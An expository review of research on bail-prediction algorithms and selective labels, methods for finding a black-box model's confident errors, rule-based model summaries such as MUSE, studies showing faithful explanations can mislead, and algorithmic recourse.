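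To make the comparison fair, they grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week. Within a group, which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day, and the defendants' recorded characteristics appeared unrelated to the judge's leniency. Of the 1,628 groups, they kept the 577 with at least five judges and divided the judges in each into five equal bands by leniency.

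The judges in the second most lenient band could have made all their extra detentions by jailing the riskiest 12.0% of defendants, but only 33.2% of those detentions came from that group. The rest were spread over people with lower predicted risk.

Perhaps these judges had seen something in the lower-risk defendants that the model could not. If so, their extra detentions should have prevented about as many failures as the model's choices would have. Kleinberg and colleagues checked this with contraction, using the most lenient band of judges in place of a single judge:

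| Compared with the most lenient judges | Rise in share jailed | Fall in failures to appear |
|---|---|---|
| What stricter judges did | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Detaining by predicted risk, for the same fall in failures | 6.3 points | 18.7% |
| Detaining by predicted risk, for the same rise in jailing | 13.0 points | 32.9% |

The stricter judges jailed about twice as many extra people as they needed to. This is the study's most reliable result because it doesn't rely on guesses about what jailed defendants would have done. The most lenient judges might still be unusually good at picking out the few people they jail, which would make any algorithm that starts from their decisions look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this and found evidence against it.

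The better-known figures come from a different exercise, a simulation in which the algorithm makes every release decision in the city. If the number of people jailed stayed the same, failures to appear would fall by 24.7%. Alternatively, 41.9% fewer people could be jailed with no increase in failures to appear. These figures are from the published article, and those in the working paper differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

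In this simulation the algorithm also releases people whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues had to impute those people's outcomes from similar defendants who were released. They took the imputed outcomes from a separate part of the data, so that the model could not benefit from errors it had learned in training. This does not correct for unobservables, factors missing from the data that can make jailed defendants riskier than they appear. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that treating jailed and released defendants as comparable is a strong assumption, but they found "qualitatively" similar results even when they assumed that unobservables mattered a great deal. An algorithm could therefore probably do better than the judges did, but the 41.9% figure is less certain than the 32.9% in the table.

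Logistic regression also beat the judges, though the boosted trees' gains were about 25% larger. Much of the benefit came simply from ranking defendants consistently by risk.

### A model of the judges themselves

Kleinberg and colleagues then trained a second model, which predicts the probability that a judge would release a given defendant instead of how the defendant would behave. They turned these probabilities into a rule that releases defendants in order, starting with those judges were most likely to release.

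This "predicted judge" uses only what is in the file, while a real judge also sees the person. The predicted judge outperformed the real judges by a wide margin, although the real judges should have done better if what they see in court helps them. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences on judges, such as their mood or a defendant's appearance, are mostly noise.

That conclusion holds for the judges as a group. The model averages over many decisions, which removes individual judges' good hunches as well as their occasional mistakes. Some judges may have useful private information that the noise in other judges' decisions outweighs. Later evidence on judges who override an algorithm suggests that a minority have such information.

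### Could the judges have been pursuing other aims?

An algorithm that is better than judges at preventing missed court dates may not make better bail decisions if judges also have other goals. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. Because of it, they do not extend their conclusions to sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse, which are not measured in the data.

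For bail, they considered two other aims in detail. Judges might have been trying to prevent violence, regardless of New York law. But ranking defendants by their risk of failing to appear also reduced every other category of crime, because the risks tend to go together. A model trained on violent crime did better still and could cut murders, rapes and robberies by 57.3% without any increase in jailing.

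Judges might also have been trying to limit racial disparities. Of the defendants in the study, 48.8% were African-American and 33.3% Hispanic. Race was not an input to the model, but other inputs can be correlated with it. Kleinberg and colleagues found that a release policy could reduce crime and the jail population while also lowering the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. They say this takes an "appropriately done" re-ranking, so a city would have to choose to do it and would not get the same result just by switching to an algorithm.

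The make-up of the jail population is also only one way to measure fairness. Another is whether white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released have the same chance of release. This second measure is closer to the legal idea of disparate impact, but it is much harder to calculate because it depends on how jailed defendants would have behaved had they been released.

Other aims are harder to rule out. A judge may release a risky defendant because she would otherwise lose her job or leave her children without a parent. In the simulation, each person jailed counts the same. Many judges also set an amount of money for bail instead of simply ordering release or detention, so they have to guess what the defendant can pay as well as how risky she is. Kleinberg and colleagues treated the two guesses as one decision and report that this made little practical difference.

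The New York judges who were compared with the algorithm already had some statistical help. They received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist that included whether the defendant had a phone, a local address and a full-time occupation.

To see whether New York was unusual, Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151,461 people arrested for felonies between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban counties. Most of the states involved ask judges to consider public safety as well as flight, so here the model predicted whether a defendant would fail to appear or be arrested again. In simulation, it reduced crime by 18.8% at the same release rate, or the number of people jailed by 24.5% at the same crime rate. Both gains were smaller than in New York.

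Ashesh Rambachan examined judges' aims and private information more formally in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024). A judge who releases a high-risk defendant may have made a mistake, may have known something extra, or may care less about that kind of misconduct. Rambachan worked out when researchers can use data to distinguish the first explanation from the other two. He estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues, but more cautiously, because the estimate is a lower limit and leaves open whether the other judges predict badly or just have different priorities.

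### What happens when judges get an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use an algorithm as an aid, and did not propose to let it decide who goes to jail. They warned that judges might not follow it. Courts in several states were already using simpler risk scores, so there was some evidence on whether judges follow such advice.

A 2018 report from the American Constitution Society examined two states that had adopted risk assessments to jail fewer low-risk offenders. The tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants, but incarceration rates hardly changed. Some judges followed the recommendations closely, while others largely disregarded them. A simulation that assumes every judge complies is therefore a poor guide to results in a court where most do not.

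In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of that group did no better than if they had chosen cases at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, so a court that banned all overrides would lose good decisions too. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant private information and to react less to striking events. Private information can therefore be valuable, as defenders of judicial discretion say, but few judges in this setting used it well.

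The clearest evidence comes from experiments that give judges a risk score in some cases, chosen at random, and withhold it in others. Randomisation also gets around part of the selective labels problem. Suppose each group has 100 cases. Because the groups are alike, each should contain about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released. If 20 released defendants fail to appear without the score and 17 with it, the score led judges to detain about 3 more people who would have failed to appear. If judges with the score detained 10 more people in all, researchers can infer that the other 7 or so would have come back to court, without knowing which of the detained defendants those were.

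Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues built a statistical framework on this kind of reasoning and applied it to a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. The score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. These results contrast sharply with those from New York, but the score in the trial was a simple points system, much cruder than boosted trees, so both results can be right. In a commentary on this work, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) credits Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving the rules of thumb that people now use to evaluate systems on selectively labeled data.

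### When every expert agrees

Contraction works only when decision-makers disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, no judge's records can show what such defendants do after release. This problem affects training as well as evaluation, because a model cannot learn from outcomes that nobody has seen, even if the data contain everything the judges knew.

Maria De-Arteaga, Artur Dubrawski and Alexandra Chouldechova proposed a way to use this agreement in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018). When experts nearly always make the same decision about a type of case, the method adds those cases to the training data and treats the decision as correct. For example, if all judges detain defendants of some type, the model learns to treat them as high-risk. When it is unclear whether the experts are right, researchers can instead use these cases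 to check where a model trained only on observed outcomes differs from the experts' consistent decisions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues developed the idea further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). Their example is a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where staff decide which calls to investigate and may never learn what happened in the other cases. In simulations of this, they hid the outcomes of uninvestigated cases during training but scored the models on the true outcomes of all test cases. Combining observed outcomes with consistent expert decisions gave the best results everywhere except in the method's known failure mode. The obvious danger is a prejudice that all the experts share, because it produces the same agreement in the data as real expertise. In some simulations, they varied this shared bias and measured how often the models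 correctly cleared women.

This approach and the bail study take opposite views of experts, but their claims are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges' departures from their usual pattern are mostly noise, while De-Arteaga and colleagues trust the pattern itself. The success of the predicted judge gives some support to De-Arteaga and colleagues' view, since that model consists only of the judges' common pattern.

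In medicine, labels are selective because doctors decide whom to test for a disease. Medical datasets often add a further error by recording untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group of patients less often than another, a model trained on these records will underestimate how common the disease is in the less-tested group. In bail data, it is at least clear that the outcomes of jailed defendants are missing.

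Some decision-makers can collect the missing outcomes by changing their decisions. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) studies policies that accept some doubtful cases to see how they turn out, and that are updated as the results come in. When all applicants look alike, the best policy is a threshold that starts generous and becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate. Early acceptances lead to greater losses on average, but they improve every later decision. A bank can measure those losses in unpaid loans. A court that released people partly to learn from the outcomes would be accepting missed hearings and new crimes, and would have to justify that to the victims.

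## Finding a black-box model's errors and explaining its behaviour

Nobody can find out how a jailed defendant would have behaved, but in other fields people can pay someone to supply a missing label, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. As an intern at Microsoft Research in 2016, Lakkaraju worked with Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Eric Horvitz on how to find a model's mistakes using a limited number of these labels. She also worked with Kamar, Caruana and Leskovec on summarising a black-box model's behaviour in readable rules.

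### Searching for confident mistakes

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that learns to tell cats from dogs using pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes here, so the model may ignore noses and whiskers. When it later sees a white dog, it confidently labels the dog a cat.

The white dog is an unknown unknown, a case that a model gets wrong with high confidence. The model's confidence score doesn't reveal such errors, so finding them requires an oracle, usually a person, that can supply the true labels for only a limited number of cases. The method doesn't need the model's training data or access to its internal workings. The user picks a critical class for which false positives are serious, such as "cat" in this example, and the method searches the cases that the model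 confidently assigned to that class.

The search can succeed only if the errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. If the features did not include colour, for example, finding one white dog would not help find others.

The first step divides the confident predictions into partitions, each described by a pattern such as "white and short-haired". The Apriori algorithm generates the candidate patterns. Each pattern has a penalty, which is lower if the pattern is short, if its cases have similar features and confidence scores, and if those cases differ from the cases of other patterns. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the pattern that covers the most new cases relative to its penalty, until the chosen patterns cover every case. A case that fits several chosen patterns goes to the partition whose average member is closest to it.

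Lakkaraju and her co-authors cite a guarantee that the total cost is at most about ln N times the minimum, where N is the number of cases. But that guarantee assumes positive costs, and their formula subtracts the distances between partitions, which can make a cost negative. They also chose the formula's weights by minimising the total cost, and shrinking the weights on the penalties is enough to lower that total.

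The second step decides which partition to sample next. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each question to the oracle earns

utility = 1(the true label is not the critical class) − γ × cost of the question

The first term is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise. Costs range from 0 to 1, and γ is 0.2 in the experiments, so a question with a cost of 1 scores 0.8 if it reveals an unknown unknown and −0.2 if it doesn't.

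The algorithm samples one case from each partition. After that, it always picks the partition with the highest average utility plus a bonus for uncertainty, much like the tree search for treatment regimes. Because it never draws the same case twice, a partition's contents change as it goes. It therefore gives older results less weight, using the factor

cases left in the partition now ÷ cases left at the time of the older result

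Suppose a partition started with 50 cases, and the algorithm had drawn 10 by the time of some earlier result and has drawn 20 by now. The factor is 30/40, so the earlier result counts for 0.75 of a new one. If the algorithm has not returned to the partition since, the factor stays at 1. (The sentence that introduces the formula in the paper inverts the ratio, which would give old results *more* weight.)

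The reason for this discount is weaker than it looks, because the draws within a partition are random and their order gives no information about the cases that remain. Ten errors followed by ten correct predictions should lead to the same estimate for the remaining 30 cases as the reverse order. A plain average would use all the information in the draws.

### Results on four datasets

| Data | Task | Source of the errors | Critical class |
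|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film-review snippets | Positive or negative | Training data lacks some groups of negative snippets | Positive |
| 10,000 sentences about films | Subjective or objective | Training data lacks some groups of sentences | Objective |
| 50,000 Amazon reviews | Positive or negative | Model trained on electronics, tested on books | Positive |
| 25,000 photographs | Cat or dog | Training photographs show only black dogs, and no black cats | Cat |

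Lakkaraju and colleagues treated predictions with a confidence above 0.65 as confident and let the algorithm check 20% of them. They tested the partitions by measuring entropy, which is low when a few partitions hold most of the errors. Entropy was 32% to 37% lower than for random partitions of the same sizes, and also lower than for partitions made by k-means, a standard clustering method.

They judged the bandit by its regret, the utility it loses compared with always choosing the best partition. Their bandit had the lowest regret on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an existing bandit with a fixed discount of 0.5 did slightly better, though its results depended heavily on the discount chosen. On the photographs, the complete method also beat two alternatives: asking about the least confident predictions, and asking about the cases least like the training data, even though the second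 requires access to that data. The bandit seldom returned to a partition of white cats, which the model had seen in training, and went through a small partition of white chihuahuas early on.

In three of the datasets, the researchers had created the errors by leaving whole groups out of the training data, so the errors were bound to cluster. The Amazon reviews were the only dataset with a difference that the researchers had not created by deleting cases, and the rival bandit algorithm performed better on it.

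### Which errors are worth finding?

The utility formula gives the same credit for the fiftieth white dog as for the first. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, argue that a user who wants to understand a model's limits learns little from near-duplicates. The bandit tends to find such near-duplicates because it returns to parts of the data where it has already found errors. In their test on photographs, most of the first five errors from an ideal bandit policy were tabby cats of the same type near a cage.

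Bansal and Weld instead score a set of errors by how well it covers the test data. Each test case adds the model's confidence in its prediction for that case, multiplied by the case's similarity to the nearest error found. An error much like one already found, such as a second tabby near the same cage, therefore adds almost nothing. By this measure, their method beat the 2016 bandit by 24% to 46%, but they acknowledge that the bandit was built to maximise something else. They also ran the bandit on k-means clusters instead of its own partitions.

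Lakkaraju and colleagues had anticipated the objection and suggested extending the method to cases where further examples of an error type become less useful once enough have been found, for instance after someone has told the engineers about it.

Maurer and Bennette (2018), in *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, questioned the definition of an unknown unknown. A model that is 65% confident should be wrong 35% of the time, so finding such errors may only confirm that its confidence scores are accurate. They instead searched for places where the model is wrong more often than its confidence implies. They scored an error made with confidence c as log(1/(1 − c)), so an error at 95% counts nearly three times as much as one at 65%. They also used a penalty to keep the errors from bunching together.

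They also found that asking about the least confident predictions scored higher on Bansal and Weld's measure than Bansal and Weld's own method on all four datasets. Bansal and Weld had reported the opposite. The objection to near-duplicates is convincing whichever result is right, but it is unclear which search deals with them best.

All these methods can find only errors already in the test data. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) had crowd workers write new examples to expose other errors. A worker sees a rule that approximates the model, such as "reviews that contain 'best' and not 'bad' are positive", and rewrites a review so that it still fits the rule but is negative. After accounting for the workers' effort, this method achieved 32% to 69% more utility than the 2016 method on three datasets. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well as choosing them with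 a bandit algorithm, so most of the gain did not come from the bandit.

In *ProbeLLM*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use one language model to write test questions with checkable answers for another. A bandit-style rule divides the effort between new topics and variations on questions that the tested model has already failed. They suggest a utility that caps the credit for each type of failure. With a cap of 5, twenty failures of one type score 5 points, while five failures of each of four types score 20. The cap answers Bansal and Weld's objection, although the utility only guides the design and is not optimised directly.

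On four models, the search found 10 to 19 clusters of failures, compared with 2 to 6 from existing benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the search and the benchmarks each produced about 240 clustered failures, so the search did not find more clusters just because it had more failures to sort. But across five models, a third to a half of the failures fit no cluster, so the old assumption that errors come in groups holds only in part. *FailureAtlas* (2025) takes a similar approach to image-generating models, where researchers can write prompts to isolate the detail that causes a failure.

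The oracle can also decide which errors belong together. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tested this on comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language. For one group of comments, their best classifier was 85.8% accurate after learning from 250 of 12,504 available labels. People had already defined these groups, so the experiment tested how few labels a program needs to learn a known group, not whether it can find an unknown one.

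In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) aim to find the cause of the errors as well. They use models that first predict concepts people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive the diagnosis from those concepts alone. They group errors that share the same mistaken concepts, and use those concepts to explain each group. The method works only for models built this way, so it would not help a user with somebody else's black-box model.

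### Describing a model subgroup by subgroup

A list of a model's errors doesn't show how the model handles other cases. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, a method that summarises a whole model in rules. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presented a later version, MUSE. Both methods need only a dataset and the black-box model's labels for it.

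The summary is a two-level decision set. Each outer rule defines a subgroup, and the unordered rules inside it describe how the model labels people in it. In one summary of a neural network that diagnoses depression, an outer rule covers men under 50. One of its inner rules gives the label "healthy" to those with past depression but no insomnia or melancholy. Another gives the label "depression" to those with past depression, insomnia, melancholy and tiredness.

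Users can choose which features define the subgroups. If a doctor asks about exercise and smoking, MUSE uses only those two features in the outer rules. The objective also discourages using the same feature at both levels, which helps keep exercise and smoking out of the inner rules.

MUSE scores a summary on three qualities:

- **Fidelity** is how often the explanation gives the same label as the model it explains.
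- **Unambiguity** requires the rules to cover as many people as possible with as little overlap as possible.
- **Interpretability** favours fewer conditions and separate features at the two levels.

In the experiments, a summary could have at most 20 rules and 5 subgroups, and each outer or inner rule could have at most 7 conditions. The algorithm starts with the best single rule, then deletes rules or swaps in new ones as long as each change improves the score enough. It repeats this on the remaining candidates and keeps the best of four results.

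Lakkaraju and her co-authors state that the result scores at least about 1/5 of the best possible. The guarantee is 1/(k + 2 + 1/k + δ), where k is the number of limits, here 3, and δ is a small positive number. It requires each limit to be a matroid constraint, which means that whenever one permitted set of rules is smaller than another, some rule from the larger set can be added to the smaller one without breaking the limit.

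The limit on subgroups fails this test. Suppose the limit is five, and compare a set of five rules about five different subgroups with a set of six rules that are all about a sixth. Both sets are permitted, but adding any of the six rules to the first set would exceed the limit. The theorem therefore does not cover the method as described. Even if it did, the constants in the objective would make the guarantee nearly as uninformative as the one for decision sets.

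### Fidelity and the user studies

The main tests used the records of about 33,000 people and a five-layer neural network that diagnosed depression. Lakkaraju and colleagues report that MUSE reached a fidelity of about 80% with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while the other methods needed at least 20 to match it. They had earlier reported about 85% for BETA. Ordinary decision sets did as well as MUSE for a given number of rules, so MUSE's advantage was in shorter rules. The 80% is hard to judge without knowing how often the network diagnosed depression. If it rarely did, a summary that labelled everyone healthy would also have high fidelity.

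They also simulated users by picking the features of interest at random, 100 times. At equal fidelity, MUSE used 22% fewer rules than a variant that first divided people by those features and then learned a separate decision set for each group. Choosing the subgroups and the inner rules together therefore made the summary shorter.

In the first user study, 33 people each saw one of three types of explanation and answered five questions. One question was whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to get the label "healthy" and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using versions of MUSE customised to each question.

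| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, customised | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian decision list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

If the three groups in the first study were equal in size, each gave 55 answers, and MUSE's lead over decision sets is about three answers. The differences in time are more striking. The gain from customisation is probably an upper limit, because the experimenters chose the right features for each question, whereas a real user would have to know which ones to ask for.

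In a third study, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME for answering questions about subgroups. LIME is a popular method that explains individual predictions with simple local models, and it was not built to answer such questions.

The experimenters marked the answers against the explanation rather than the neural network, so a participant could get every question right and still be wrong about the network wherever the explanation was wrong.

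### Can a faithful explanation mislead?

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) proved that an explanation with perfect fidelity can still mislead readers about how a model works. Suppose a model labels defendants as risky because of their race, and each neighbourhood in the data is home to only one race. An explanation that mentions only neighbourhoods could match every one of the model's labels without revealing that the model uses race.

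They also worked out a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist. Suppose users accept an explanation that disagrees with the model in up to 15% of cases. The best honest explanation disagrees in 5%. The best model without race disagrees with the original in 3%, and keeping race out of the explanation of that second model adds 2% more disagreement. The condition adds 5%, twice 3%, and 2%, which gives 13%. This is below 15%, so there is an explanation without race that users would accept.

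To produce such explanations, Lakkaraju and Bastani changed MUSE to exclude patterns that mention race or gender and to reward features that users expect to see, such as earlier missed court dates. They then tested the explanations on experts in law and criminal justice, using a bail model that relied on race and gender. The experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when shown the misleading explanation as when shown the model's actual rules.

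The experiment used deliberately misleading explanations, so it does not measure how often explanations mislead unintentionally. But ordinary MUSE could produce misleading explanations by accident, because its fidelity score cannot distinguish a feature the model uses from one that is only correlated with that feature.

Cynthia Rudin, Lakkaraju's co-author on treatment regimes, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. Konforti and colleagues cite her for the point that explanations detached from how a model makes its predictions can be inaccurate and misleading. At 80% fidelity, for example, a MUSE summary gives a different prediction from the model for one person in five. If a summary matched the model in every possible case, people could use the summary instead of the model.

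The main counterargument is that complex models typically perform better than interpretable ones, which Lakkaraju and Bastani write often makes them the more desirable choice. But in Lakkaraju's 2016 tests, decision sets scored only one to three points below the random forest. Rudin has the stronger case for tables of recorded facts like those in these tests. Her argument is harder to apply to photographs, because nobody can write a readable rule about pixels, though models that predict concepts first are one way around this.

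Another reply is that the people affected by a model often cannot replace it. In their work on unknown unknowns, Lakkaraju and her co-authors had pointed out that users of COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for sentencing, could not see the model or its training data. A defence lawyer in that position can only test the model from outside. This is a good reason to develop such tests, but it doesn't justify a court's decision to buy a closed model.

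### From explanations to recourse

At Harvard, Lakkaraju adapted the two-level rules to show what people could change to get a better decision. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, call such a change a recourse. Their method, AReS, again uses outer rules to define subgroups. Each inner rule pairs a person's current situation with a change that should reverse the model's decision. In a made-up example, rejected loan applicants under 30 might need to pay off one debt to be approved, while those over 60 might need to pay off three. Someone checking the model before its release could then ask why older applicants have to do more.

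The objective rewards recourses that work, reach many people and demand little. To find out which changes are hard, Rawal and Lakkaraju ask experts to compare features in pairs, since few people could put a number on the difficulty of raising one's income. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn such comparisons into scores, gives each feature i a cost βᵢ such that

share of experts who find i harder to change than j = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

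If 80% say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the two costs differ by ln 4, or about 1.39.

AReS also avoids one weakness of MUSE, because it checks a recourse by changing the person's features and running the black-box model again. If the model uses race rather than neighbourhood, a rule that recommends moving to another neighbourhood won't change the decision and will count as a failure. A recourse that passes this test changes the model's decision, but it may not change the person's real chance of repaying the loan.
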